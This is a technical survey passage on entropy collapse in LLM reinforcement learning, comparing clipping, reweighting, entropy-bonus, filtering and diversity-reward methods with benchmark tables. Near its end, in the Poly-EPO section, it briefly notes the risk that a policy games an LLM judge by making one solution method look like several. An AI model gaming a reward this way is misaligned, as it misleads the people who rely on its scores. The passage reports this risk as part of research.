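ADAPO's controller can't always hold entropy down. With the 32-billion-parameter model, entropy still doubled on AppWorld and nearly tripled on competition maths. The controller only varies the upper clipping limit between 1.2, the ordinary value, and 1.32. Entropy rose on the same maths problems under plain GRPO with the limit at 1.2, so even the controller's lowest setting can't push entropy down in such a run.

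GSPO, another algorithm in the comparison, clips whole responses. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response and stops the update for the entire response when that mean moves outside the range 0.9997 to 1.0004. A single token's probability can therefore change a lot if the rest of the response barely changes. With Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, GSPO completed 56% of normal tasks, the best average of any method, and entropy rose by only 2%. With the larger model, it completed 69%, 9 points behind ADAPO.

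### Restraining the most extreme tokens

Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, change the update for only a tiny share of tokens. They choose these tokens with the covariance rule, which multiplies how far a token's log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. A token with a large positive product is one whose update is likely to reduce entropy.

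Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the tokens whose product is between 1 and 5 and removes their gradient. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses both methods as baselines, gives the share of tokens selected as 0.02% of the batch.

KL-Cov instead takes the 0.02% of tokens with the highest products and adds a penalty to each. As given in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), the objective for a chosen token is

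$$
\rho_t A_t-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),
$$

with β = 1. Despite its name and its large coefficient, this is not the KL penalty that recipes removed. It measures distance from the policy that sampled the current batch, and never from the frozen reference model. It slows the chosen tokens within a round but doesn't pull them back towards the starting model. At the first update of each round, the two policies are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so the penalty has no gradient. By this formula, KL-Cov does nothing in a recipe that makes only one update per batch.

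Tokens that are both likely and highly rewarded can rarely reach Clip-Cov's threshold of 1, so the usual explanation of these methods is incomplete. That explanation, given on verl's recipe page, attributes falling entropy to those tokens. With fresh samples, the average log-probability is the negative of the average entropy, or about −0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so no token can be more than 0.37 above the average. In a group of eight responses, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, for a lone correct answer. If the average advantage is zero, the product of these two maximums is 0.98.

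Unlikely tokens in wrong responses reach the threshold easily. In the divisor example, wrong responses have an advantage of −0.58, so a token with a probability of 0.01 in one of them has a product of (−4.61 + 0.37) × (−0.58), or about 2.5. Clip-Cov therefore seems to work mainly by protecting unlikely tokens in wrong responses, much as the lower clipping limit does. Larger groups allow larger advantages, so some likely tokens would reach the threshold too.

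Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this calculation. In their 7-billion-parameter GRPO model, extreme values evidently occurred mainly in failed responses, where the top 1% of tokens accounted for 92% of the positive covariance, compared with only 10% in successful ones.

### What Clip-Cov and KL-Cov achieved

verl's recipe page reports these results for Qwen2.5 models, with averages over seven maths benchmarks:

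| Method | Average, 7B | Average, 32B | AIME 2024, 32B | AIME 2025, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov gained 2.0 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B, while Clip-Cov gained 1.8 and 4.5. KL-Cov's gains are the ones usually quoted for both methods. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times as high.

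The reported averages don't equal the plain averages of the seven scores. A plain average leaves KL-Cov's gains unchanged but puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov at 7B, by 41.7 to 41.1, so the order of the two methods at that size means little. The recipe page also describes improvements on every benchmark. KL-Cov did improve on all of them, but Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC, a set of competition problems, at both sizes.

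Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a single seed for each run. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the best average over five maths benchmarks, 27.8% compared with 24.4% for GRPO, but that entire lead comes from six competition problems. At 7B, KL-Cov averaged 35.7% compared with GRPO's 31.7%. On MATH-500, however, KL-Cov scored 68.6%, below GRPO's 71.8% and DAPO's 77.2%, which was the best score.

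In the 7B run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero afterwards. The main results table in the same paper lists 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, so the starting accuracy is uncertain, but accuracy collapsed in either case. The model had begun to write until it hit the length limit. The share of responses with a boxed final answer, which the verifier needs, fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

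Clip-Cov could do little to help the model recover. When every response in a group fails, the reward provides no gradient and the covariance products shrink to nearly zero, so Clip-Cov selects no tokens to protect. Yu and colleagues found that neither signal was active in most of the updates around the failure. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't depend on the reward, so it would still provide a gradient.

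One failed seed doesn't show how often Clip-Cov fails, or that Clip-Cov caused the failure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that when training a search agent on a small number of GPUs, Clip-Higher alone wasn't enough to stabilize entropy, and Clip-Cov was the fix that worked.

### Giving uncertain tokens a larger advantage

Cheng and colleagues proposed adding a term based on entropy to GRPO's advantage, so that a token gets a larger advantage if the model was uncertain when choosing it. This is meant to strengthen learning at points where the model could have taken a different route.

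The change can backfire. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* derives an estimate of how one token's update changes entropy. Apart from clipping and a scaling factor, the estimate is the token's advantage multiplied by

$$
-\pi(1-\pi)(\log\pi+H),
$$

where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. As in the covariance rule, the factor is negative for likely tokens and positive for unlikely ones.

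The paper also finds that entropy changes more at positions where it is already high. A larger advantage at those positions amplifies the change but doesn't reverse its direction, so if most updates are reducing entropy, the fix makes it fall faster. This happened on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where entropy fell faster than with plain GRPO once it began to decline. Jin and colleagues also found that Cheng and colleagues' method did not prevent entropy collapse on this model.

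GTPO, by Tan and Pan, also gives uncertain tokens larger advantages, and it sped up the fall in entropy in the same test. Simoni and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which controls entropy growth caused by negative updates. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was still close to GRPO's, but its pass@64 was 3 to 7 points lower.

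Another method in that comparison, EP-GRPO, also adjusts advantages using entropy and adds a signal based on comparing the policy with a reference model. It retained the widest range of correct solution methods, but its average accuracy was slightly below GRPO's at both sizes.

### Weighting tokens by their predicted effect

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* proposes STEER, which predicts how much each token's update will change entropy and reduces the weight of tokens whose predicted change is too large, especially if it is a large fall.

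STEER weights tokens because earlier methods deal with only part of entropy collapse. Clip-Higher, for example, strengthens the reward for unlikely tokens but does not directly address the updates that lower entropy, whereas STEER's weights can do both.

STEER reportedly kept entropy stable and beat other methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks. The models tested had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. STEER also worked with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which makes it one of the more widely tested methods here.

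The entropy prediction behind this fix is less accurate than the paper suggests. The predicted and actual entropy changes had an ordinary correlation of 0.39 to 0.42 and a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72. The covariance estimate it was compared with did much worse, with correlations close to zero, but a correlation of 0.42 still accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The very small average squared error that the paper emphasizes is weak evidence, because the entropy changes themselves are small. The derivation also ignores the effect of shared weights.

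### Weighting tokens by their probability

REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of a token's log-probability from its advantage. One version of it, REPO-D, is mathematically an entropy bonus estimated from the sampled tokens. The version they tested most, REPO-R, rescales each advantage in proportion to its size:

$$
A'=A-\zeta\,|A|\log\pi.
$$

Since log π is negative, a positive ζ increases the reward for unlikely tokens in correct responses and reduces the punishment for unlikely tokens in wrong ones. At the maximum ζ of 0.05, a token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more reward in a correct response or 23% less punishment in a wrong one. For a token with probability 0.9, the change is only 0.5%. After each round, a controller doubles ζ if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if above. If entropy stays too high, ζ becomes negative and the effect reverses.

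They added REPO-R to GRPO and trained Qwen3-32B with three seeds per setting. The table also includes RLOO, which always trains on fresh samples. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| | GRPO | GRPO with REPO-R | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 4 | 77% ± 2 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 46% ± 3 | 54% ± 6 | 61% ± 6 |
| Change in entropy, AppWorld | −57% | +7% | −36% |
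| AIME 2024 | 51% ± 1 | 49% ± 2 | 53% ± 1 |
| AIME 2025 | 36% ± 2 | 35% ± 2 | 39% ± 1 |
| Change in entropy, AIME | +40% | +117% | +28% |

REPO-R helped on AppWorld, where GRPO had lost more than half of its entropy. It didn't help on competition maths, where entropy was already rising. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models were heavily optimized for AIME before these experiments, leaving little to explore. They also chose each AIME checkpoint by its test score because they had no separate validation set, so all the AIME figures are somewhat inflated.

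RLOO had the highest average in every row of accuracy scores without any adjustment for entropy. This suggests that much of REPO-R's benefit comes from repairing damage done by repeated updates on older samples. The drawback of fresh samples is that generation and training have to take turns, while methods that tolerate older samples can run both at once.

Andre He, Fried and Welleck apply a related idea to whole solutions instead of single tokens. They add a reward based on how a solution's probability ranks among the sampled solutions, so that rarer correct solutions count for more.

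### Separate weights for successes and failures

Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the loss for tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. Tokens with negative advantages keep their full weight. They tried three ways to set λ. The first keeps λ at 0 for the first half of the run, so the model trains only on tokens with negative advantages, then raises it steadily to 1. The second raises λ from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the data. The third starts λ at 0 and adjusts it by 0.05 at each step, up when entropy is above 0.2 nats and down when it is below.

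The entropy-guided version ended with an entropy of 0.19 nats and had the best average maths accuracy of the three, 45.7%. The two-stage version ended with more entropy, 0.33 nats, but its accuracy was 44.9%. It did worst on tasks outside maths when allowed 64 attempts, averaging 46.5% compared with 52.5% for GRPO.

W-REINFORCE similarly gives less weight to all positive examples. The recipe for QwenLong-L1.5, a model trained for long documents, instead drops examples with negative advantages, depending on the current entropy. Jin and colleagues see the two approaches as closely related, but they trained their own models only on maths.

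### How the methods compare on one model

Jin and colleagues also ran several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same 17,000 maths problems. As a control, they included random positive clipping, which removes the gradient from a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages. The maths scores are averages over five benchmarks, and code scores come from LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Final entropy | Maths, one attempt | Maths, pass@64 | Code, one attempt |
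|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |
| Random positive clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
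| Positive-advantage reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on maths hardly depends on the method. All eight scores lie within 2.2 points of each other, and the table doesn't report the spread between seeds. One of the two best methods kept entropy near 0.2 nats, while entropy collapsed under the other.

The difference is clearer at 64 attempts. Every run that ended with more entropy than the standard GRPO run also had a higher pass@64. Clip-Cov's lead of 4.6 points comes mostly from problems that the base model could already solve. On MATH-500, the base model's pass@64 was 95.6%. It fell to 90.8% after training with GRPO and was 95.8% after training with Clip-Cov.

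All the models trained only on maths, but plain GRPO also raised single-attempt accuracy on code from 3.6% to 12.4%. Models trained with Clip-Higher or the entropy-guided reweighting scored more than 40% lower than plain GRPO on this measure, and those trained with Clip-Cov or KL-Cov scored more than a third lower. Their pass@64 on code stayed within about 2 points of GRPO's, so they could solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably.

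The random control scored 44.9% on single attempts, almost the same as Clip-Cov's 45.0%. Clip-Cov, which chooses tokens by covariance, preserved more entropy and scored 2.7 points higher on pass@64 in maths. These results support Clip-Cov much less strongly than the gains on the recipe page do, at least for a model already specialized in maths.

The table below lists each method's main result and its most important known failure. Figures in different rows come from different experiments, so they can't be compared.

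| Method | What it does to a token | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | Lets an unlikely token in a correct response rise further each round | Qwen3-8B on AppWorld: 40% to 51% | Entropy can run away; 16-bit rounding can cancel the effect |
| ADAPO | Gives that token more or less room depending on entropy | Qwen3-32B on AppWorld: 73% to 78% over a fixed higher limit | Entropy still doubled or nearly tripled at 32B |
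| GSPO | Stops its update only when the whole response has moved too far | Qwen3-8B on AppWorld: 56%, entropy up 2% | 9 points behind ADAPO at 32B |
| Clip-Cov | Removes its gradient if it is among the randomly chosen high-covariance tokens | Maths average up 1.8 points at 7B and 4.5 at 32B | One 7B run fell to 0.2% on MATH-500 |
| KL-Cov | Holds it near the previous policy if its covariance is among the highest | Maths average up 2.0 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B | 1.5 points below GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
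| Entropy added to the advantage | Increases its advantage where the model is uncertain | Maths accuracy up 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy still collapses, sometimes faster |
| STEER | Reduces its weight if the predicted entropy change is large | Reported gains on nine benchmarks | Predictions correlate only about 0.4 with actual changes |
| REPO-R | Favours it if it is unlikely, when entropy is low | Qwen3-32B on AppWorld: 67% to 73% | No gain on AIME, where entropy more than doubled |
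| Positive-advantage reweighting | Reduces its weight in correct responses when entropy is low | Maths accuracy up 0.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Code accuracy of 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO |

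## Which fixes set an entropy level or change the samples?

Methods that react to measured entropy keep it near a chosen level better than a fixed entropy bonus does. Changes to sampling, such as making one update per batch, slow the loss of entropy but don't hold it at a chosen level. None of these methods directly controls how many different solutions a model finds, but objectives that reward variety among whole responses aim to.

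### The fixed entropy bonus

The simplest way to keep entropy up is to add it to the objective:

$$
J_\alpha(\theta)=J(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t\right],
$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t and α sets the strength of the bonus. This controls token entropy, which a model can keep high just by varying its wording.

Choosing α is difficult. He and colleagues tried five values on one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner with the larger values. If a workable value exists for that checkpoint, it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Yet in their preliminary runs, 0.005 had worked better than 0.001, with less loss of entropy and higher test scores. The effect of α also depends on the training problems.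 Two runs with α = 0.001 differed only in their maths dataset, and entropy fell steadily in one and rose steadily in the other.

The optimal policy under an entropy bonus helps explain this sensitivity. It gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where Q is the token's value, and applies this formula to every token in the vocabulary, including those that make no sense in context. Suppose a position has one sensible next token and 149,999 stray ones, each of which lowers the expected reward by only 0.01 because the model can usually recover from one odd word. If we ignore the bonus from later tokens, the optimum is as follows:

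| α | Combined probability of the stray tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | practically zero |
| 0.0005 | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | 87% |
| 0.005 | 99.995% |

Each stray token is slightly worse, but there are so many that a small increase in α shifts most of the probability to them. The threshold also depends on how much a stray token reduces the expected reward. That reduction differs between positions and probably shrinks as the model gets better at recovering from mistakes, so a coefficient that is safe early in a run can be too large later.

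A KL penalty avoids this problem because, unlike an entropy bonus, it weights each token by its reference probability. If the reference model gives the stray tokens a combined probability of 0.01%, they stay below that share at any β.

*HEALing Entropy Collapse* reports this failure in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With α = 0.001, the model's entropy exploded late in training and it produced disordered, incoherent text. Still, its benchmark averages were close to those from training on what appears to be the same data without a bonus, at about 0.3 points lower in medicine, 0.9 lower in physics and 0.9 higher in code.

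### Adjusting the bonus to a target

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with a rule that reacts to measured entropy. They set a target of 0.2 nats and a step size of 0.005, and started the coefficient c at zero. At each training step the algorithm measures the entropy of the sampled responses. It then

1. applies the bonus with strength c if entropy is at or below the target, and no bonus otherwise;
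2. raises c by 0.005 for the next step if entropy is below the target, and lowers it by 0.005 if entropy is above.

The printed rule would make c negative whenever entropy starts above the target, but the paper also requires a coefficient of at least zero, which implies a floor. With invented entropy readings, the rule works like this:

| Step | Measured entropy | c | Bonus applied |
|---|---|---|---|
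| 1 | 0.21 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.015 | none |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A single reading below the target raises the bonus to 0.005, which ruined the model when it stayed on permanently. The rule can use such large values because it switches the bonus off as soon as entropy recovers. It sets only a floor, since nothing in it pushes entropy down.

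In a run with four updates per batch, where entropy had collapsed quickly, adding this rule prevented the collapse and raised test scores. Entropy was acceptably stable with one or two updates per batch but still fluctuated with four, and He and colleagues advise against using the rule when there are many. They suspect that the bonus, which acts on the whole vocabulary, raises the probability of many unintended tokens.

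The rule may add little when a recipe already uses fresh samples. Their maths-only 7B model, trained with the rule and two updates per batch, scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, 0.6 points more than their run with one update per batch and no bonus. The comparison is rough because the two runs also differed in training data and in their schedule of response lengths.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of switch to token weights. When average entropy is below 0.3 nats, it multiplies the advantage of the least likely 10% of tokens in correct responses by 1.1. When entropy recovers, training reverts to ordinary GRPO.

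The exact strength of a correction matters much less if the algorithm can turn it off. In their tests without this switch, a multiplier of only 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and 2.0 or more made it diverge. With the switch, every multiplier from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy oscillating around the target.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method reached 44.2% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 23.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 37.1% and 17.7% for a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty and filtered out uninformative groups. Its pass@32 also stayed above the baseline's throughout 5,000 steps. Like the adaptive bonus, the method controls token entropy. The higher pass@32 suggests that its solutions were also more varied, but the algorithm doesn't measure that variety.

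### Filtering responses to follow an entropy curve

Entrocraft, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, leaves the objective alone and changes which sampled responses the model learns from. The user chooses a range for entropy. Before each update, the algorithm compares the current entropy with that range:

- If entropy is too low, it discards every response with a positive advantage.
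- If entropy is too high, it discards every response with a negative advantage.
- If entropy is within the range, it keeps them all.

In the divisor example, where two of eight responses are correct, the model would learn only from the six wrong ones while entropy was too low.

Li and colleagues base the filter on a proof that reinforcing a sufficiently likely response lowers entropy and that suppressing one raises it. The proof covers a single sampled response. On average, learning only from correct responses moves the policy the same way as learning only from wrong ones, so part of the filter's effect probably comes from clipping, sampling noise or the optimizer. In practice, the filter works and moves entropy to a new level within a few steps.

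That speed let them compare entropy schedules. One run held entropy at about 0.5 nats. Two others lowered it from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The run with the fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, and its accuracy dropped. Both declining schedules stayed stable, and the linear one did slightly better.

A fixed entropy target becomes harder to hold as the model improves, because raising entropy requires wrong responses. At a 90% success rate, a group of eight responses contains only 0.8 wrong ones on average, so the filter bases its updates on very few samples. A falling target requires fewer of these updates late in the run. The best schedule therefore ended with entropy at a level that other researchers would consider low, which suggests that when entropy falls can matter more than its final value.

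The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The averages cover MATH-500, AMC-23 and AIME.

| Method | Average, one attempt | Average pass@32 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 74.0% | 8.9% | 40.0% |
| with a fixed entropy bonus | 47.0% | 71.9% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| with Clip-Higher | 47.4% | 75.5% | 10.8% | 40.0% |
| with Clip-Cov | 48.2% | 71.7% | 10.8% | 33.3% |
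| with Entrocraft | 53.0% | 78.2% | 15.1% | 46.7% |

(The paper prints 53.5% for Entrocraft's single-attempt average, but the three scores average 53.0%.)

Entrocraft's gain in single-attempt accuracy is by far the largest in the table. Its pass@32 on AIME rises by two problems out of 30, a relative increase of 17%, whereas the abstract claims a 50% increase in pass@K. Entrocraft also helped less when Li and colleagues added it to GSPO, which clips whole responses. Average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 49.8%, and accuracy on AMC-23 fell slightly.

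The longer runs are better evidence that controlling entropy helps models keep improving. Between 100,000 and 400,000 training samples, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 went from 9.9% to 9.4%, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2% and Clip-Cov's from 10.9% to 15.0%. On MATH-500, Clip-Cov was ahead of Entrocraft at 300,000 samples, but then its entropy exploded and its accuracy fell. Entrocraft controls token entropy more closely than any other method here, but it cannot distinguish entropy that produces new ways of solving a problem from entropy that produces new phrasing.

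### Fewer updates and a higher temperature

Making one update per batch means that each update uses samples from the current model, and in long-reasoning runs it adds almost no time per step. For 1,000 steps on the same hardware, He and colleagues needed 116 hours with one update per batch, 114 with two and 118 with four, because generating the responses takes most of the time. However, the model gets fewer updates from each batch and learns more slowly at first.

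Collecting more data doesn't compensate for extra updates. With four updates per batch, entropy collapsed at least as fast with 256 problems per batch as with 64. Larger batches and larger groups did improve test scores when there was only one update per batch.

Entropy can still collapse with a single update per batch. Luo and colleagues' baseline used one update per batch and a temperature of 1.0, yet its entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on AIME peaked at about the same time. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, the baseline's entropy didn't fall below 0.2 until about step 5,000. The gradual decline that He and colleagues saw with one update per batch was also in a model of this kind, with 7 billion parameters. The starting model may explain much of the disagreement about whether fresh samples are enough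 to preserve entropy.

Temperature changes the samples more directly. At temperature τ, the model samples each token with probability proportional to $\pi(v)^{1/\tau}$. For the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes the probabilities to 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. This lowers entropy from 0.80 to 0.48 nats without changing the model's weights. Responses in a group are then more alike, so GRPO has fewer differences to learn from.

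He and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 while training an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and the model learned more slowly. Training at 1.0 gave better final results on AIME 2025, with both models tested at 0.6. Entropy still declined eventually at 1.0. Both runs also used the adaptive bonus, so the comparison is better evidence about learning than about how long temperature alone can preserve entropy.

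Temperature sets the samples' initial token entropy but doesn't stop training from sharpening the model. The number of updates per batch affects how fast the model sharpens. Neither setting directly controls the variety of solutions.

### Adding data from other domains

A model trained on very few problems loses entropy especially fast. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* addresses this with HEAL, a method that combines 32 problems from a target subject with 384 commonsense questions.

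HEAL chooses the commonsense questions by multiplying two scores and favoring high products. The first score is highest when the model answers correctly half of the time and falls to zero when it is always right or always wrong. The second is the average entropy of the most uncertain 20% of tokens in the model's responses.

Mixing in this data raised entropy on the target subject, but not to the level seen on the commonsense questions. HEAL therefore adds a second reward based on each response's entropy curve, the sequence of its token entropies. A response to a target problem gets an extra point if the curve closest to its own comes from a commonsense response rather than another response from the target subject.

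The extra point is as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong response with the right kind of curve gets the same reward as a correct response without one. This changes the reward much more than the small bonuses above.

HEAL's similarity measure doesn't depend on the level of entropy, although the paper describes the reward as aligning both level and variation. Before comparing two entropy curves, HEAL passes each through a softmax, which turns the values into proportions that sum to 1. Adding 0.5 nats at every position leaves those proportions unchanged. The comparison depends on where the peaks are and how high they are relative to the rest of the curve. Entropy on the target subject still rose in the experiments, perhaps because entropy can't go below zero and a curve with taller peaks tends to have a higher average.

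The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The code columns use different measures: one attempt on HumanEval+ and ten on LiveCodeBench.

| Training problems | Medicine | Physics | HumanEval+, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 target | 49.2% | 42.6% | 72.0% | 22.8% |
| 32 target, 384 random commonsense | 49.3% | 44.1% | 74.4% | 24.6% |
| HEAL: 32 target, 384 selected commonsense | 50.8% | 47.0% | 79.9% | 27.0% |
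| 1,000 target | 56.7% | 44.6% | 78.1% | 24.0% |

In physics and code, HEAL with 32 target problems beat training on 1,000. It fell well short in medicine, by 17 points for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, presumably because answers there depend more on facts that commonsense questions can't supply.

Broader training data doesn't always help by itself. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on 32 maths problems, adding random commonsense questions lowered average maths accuracy from 52.7% to 49.0%. Using HEAL to select the questions and adding its entropy-curve reward raised accuracy to 54.6%. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward contributed more to the gain than the question selection.

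HEAL controls the shape of the entropy curve and affects token entropy only indirectly. The paper reports that responses became more diverse, but it measures diversity by the distance between their entropy curves, which can be large or small whether or not the responses use the same method.

### Rewarding variety among whole responses

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, make variety of method part of the reward. They score a set of responses instead of one response at a time:

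$$
f(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(y_i)\right)\times d(y_1,\dots,y_n),
$$

where r is the ordinary reward and d measures how diverse the set is. A language model acts as judge and groups the responses by their overall strategy, so rewording the same derivation shouldn't raise the score.

Multiplying correctness by diversity keeps the model from optimizing only one of them. A set of varied but wrong responses gets zero reward, whereas a separate diversity bonus would still give it some. A set of identical correct responses gets less than a varied correct set.

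To avoid sampling a new group for every set, the algorithm draws N responses to a prompt and forms many overlapping sets of n from them. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. Suppose that the model writes four responses, three correct ones by the same method and a wrong one by a different method. For illustration, let d be the number of distinct methods divided by n, with sets of three:

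| Set | Mean reward | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| three correct | 1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| two correct and the wrong one (three such sets) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.444 |

The average score is 0.417, so the wrong response gets an advantage of +0.028 and each correct one gets −0.009. The update therefore favours the failed attempt at a new method over another success with the old one. This lets the model keep trying a method before it works, but it could also reinforce a method that never works, at least until the wrong responses become common enough to lower the mean reward.

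Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on maths test sets, along with more varied responses and better results from majority voting. Pass@k suits this objective because both are calculated over sets of responses. The objective directly controls the variety of solutions, to the extent that the judge can recognize it, but does not constrain token entropy.

The judge also brings back the risk of reward hacking that rule-based rewards had reduced, because the policy could learn to make one method look like several.

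Semantic entropy, another measure of variety among whole responses, is the entropy of groups of responses with the same meaning. If eight responses to the divisor problem answer 12 twice, 10 three times, and 6, 8 and 16 once each, grouping them by final answer gives a semantic entropy of 1.49 nats. If all eight answers are 12, it is zero, even if the reasoning is different in every response.

On problems with one right answer, rewarding this version of semantic entropy would therefore reward mistakes. It is more useful as a sign of how uncertain the model is about a problem. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses it to order training problems from low to high semantic entropy. This ordering doesn't directly control token entropy or the variety of solutions. To preserve different correct solutions, an objective would have to group responses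 by method, as Poly-EPO does.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies change the optimizer instead of the reward. The algorithm makes n copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ of scale σ to the weights of each, and measures each copy's average reward $R_i$. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

$$
\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\epsilon_i.
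$$

This update uses no token-level advantages or probability ratios, so clipping can't lower entropy. But it still aims to maximize average reward. If the copies sample their responses at random, the copies that give correct tokens higher probability score better, so the updates keep sharpening the policy.

The pressure is weaker if each copy always writes its most likely token, because the reward then depends only on which token comes first, not on how far ahead it is. Suppose the correct token's logit is 1.0 higher than a wrong token's, and the noise changes this lead with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct token still comes first in 97.7% of the copies, so a larger lead would gain little reward. Yet the original model gives it a probability of only 73%, which leaves 0.58 nats of entropy. Evolution strategies don't directly control token entropy or the variety of solutions, so any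 entropy preserved this way is a by-product of the noise and the decoding method.

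## Is low entropy harmful?

Low entropy does little harm if a model gets one attempt at each problem, and some methods even raise accuracy by lowering entropy on purpose. It does more harm when the model gets many attempts or will be trained further. Entropy alone is a poor measure of the harm, because it falls both when a model stops producing wrong answers and when it stops producing correct ones.

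### Less variety, less to learn from

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, and average accuracy doesn't show how often that happens. If a model solves every problem half of the time, its accuracy is 50% and about 99% of groups of eight responses have mixed rewards. If it always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, its accuracy is also 50%, but no group has mixed rewards.

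*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the variety of Qwen2.5-3B's correct solutions before and after training with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. The number of held-out Python problems, out of 128, that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 before training to as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. The paper's remedy, replay, restored variety without reducing accuracy and raised the share of groups with mixed rewards.

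Wrong responses grow more alike too. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems at successive checkpoints, without separating right responses from wrong ones. The responses became less varied in wording, logic and meaning.

It is less certain that this is why accuracy levels off. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy rises with cumulative entropy, a run's entropy summed up to a given checkpoint. But cumulative entropy can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually does too, so the two would be correlated even if entropy had no effect. The algorithms that lost entropy early scored poorly on AppWorld, which is more convincing evidence. Runs whose entropy differed only near the end had about the same accuracy.

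### Can the base model solve more problems?

The best-known evidence of harm is that a base model can overtake its RL-trained version when both get enough attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models passed them at tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

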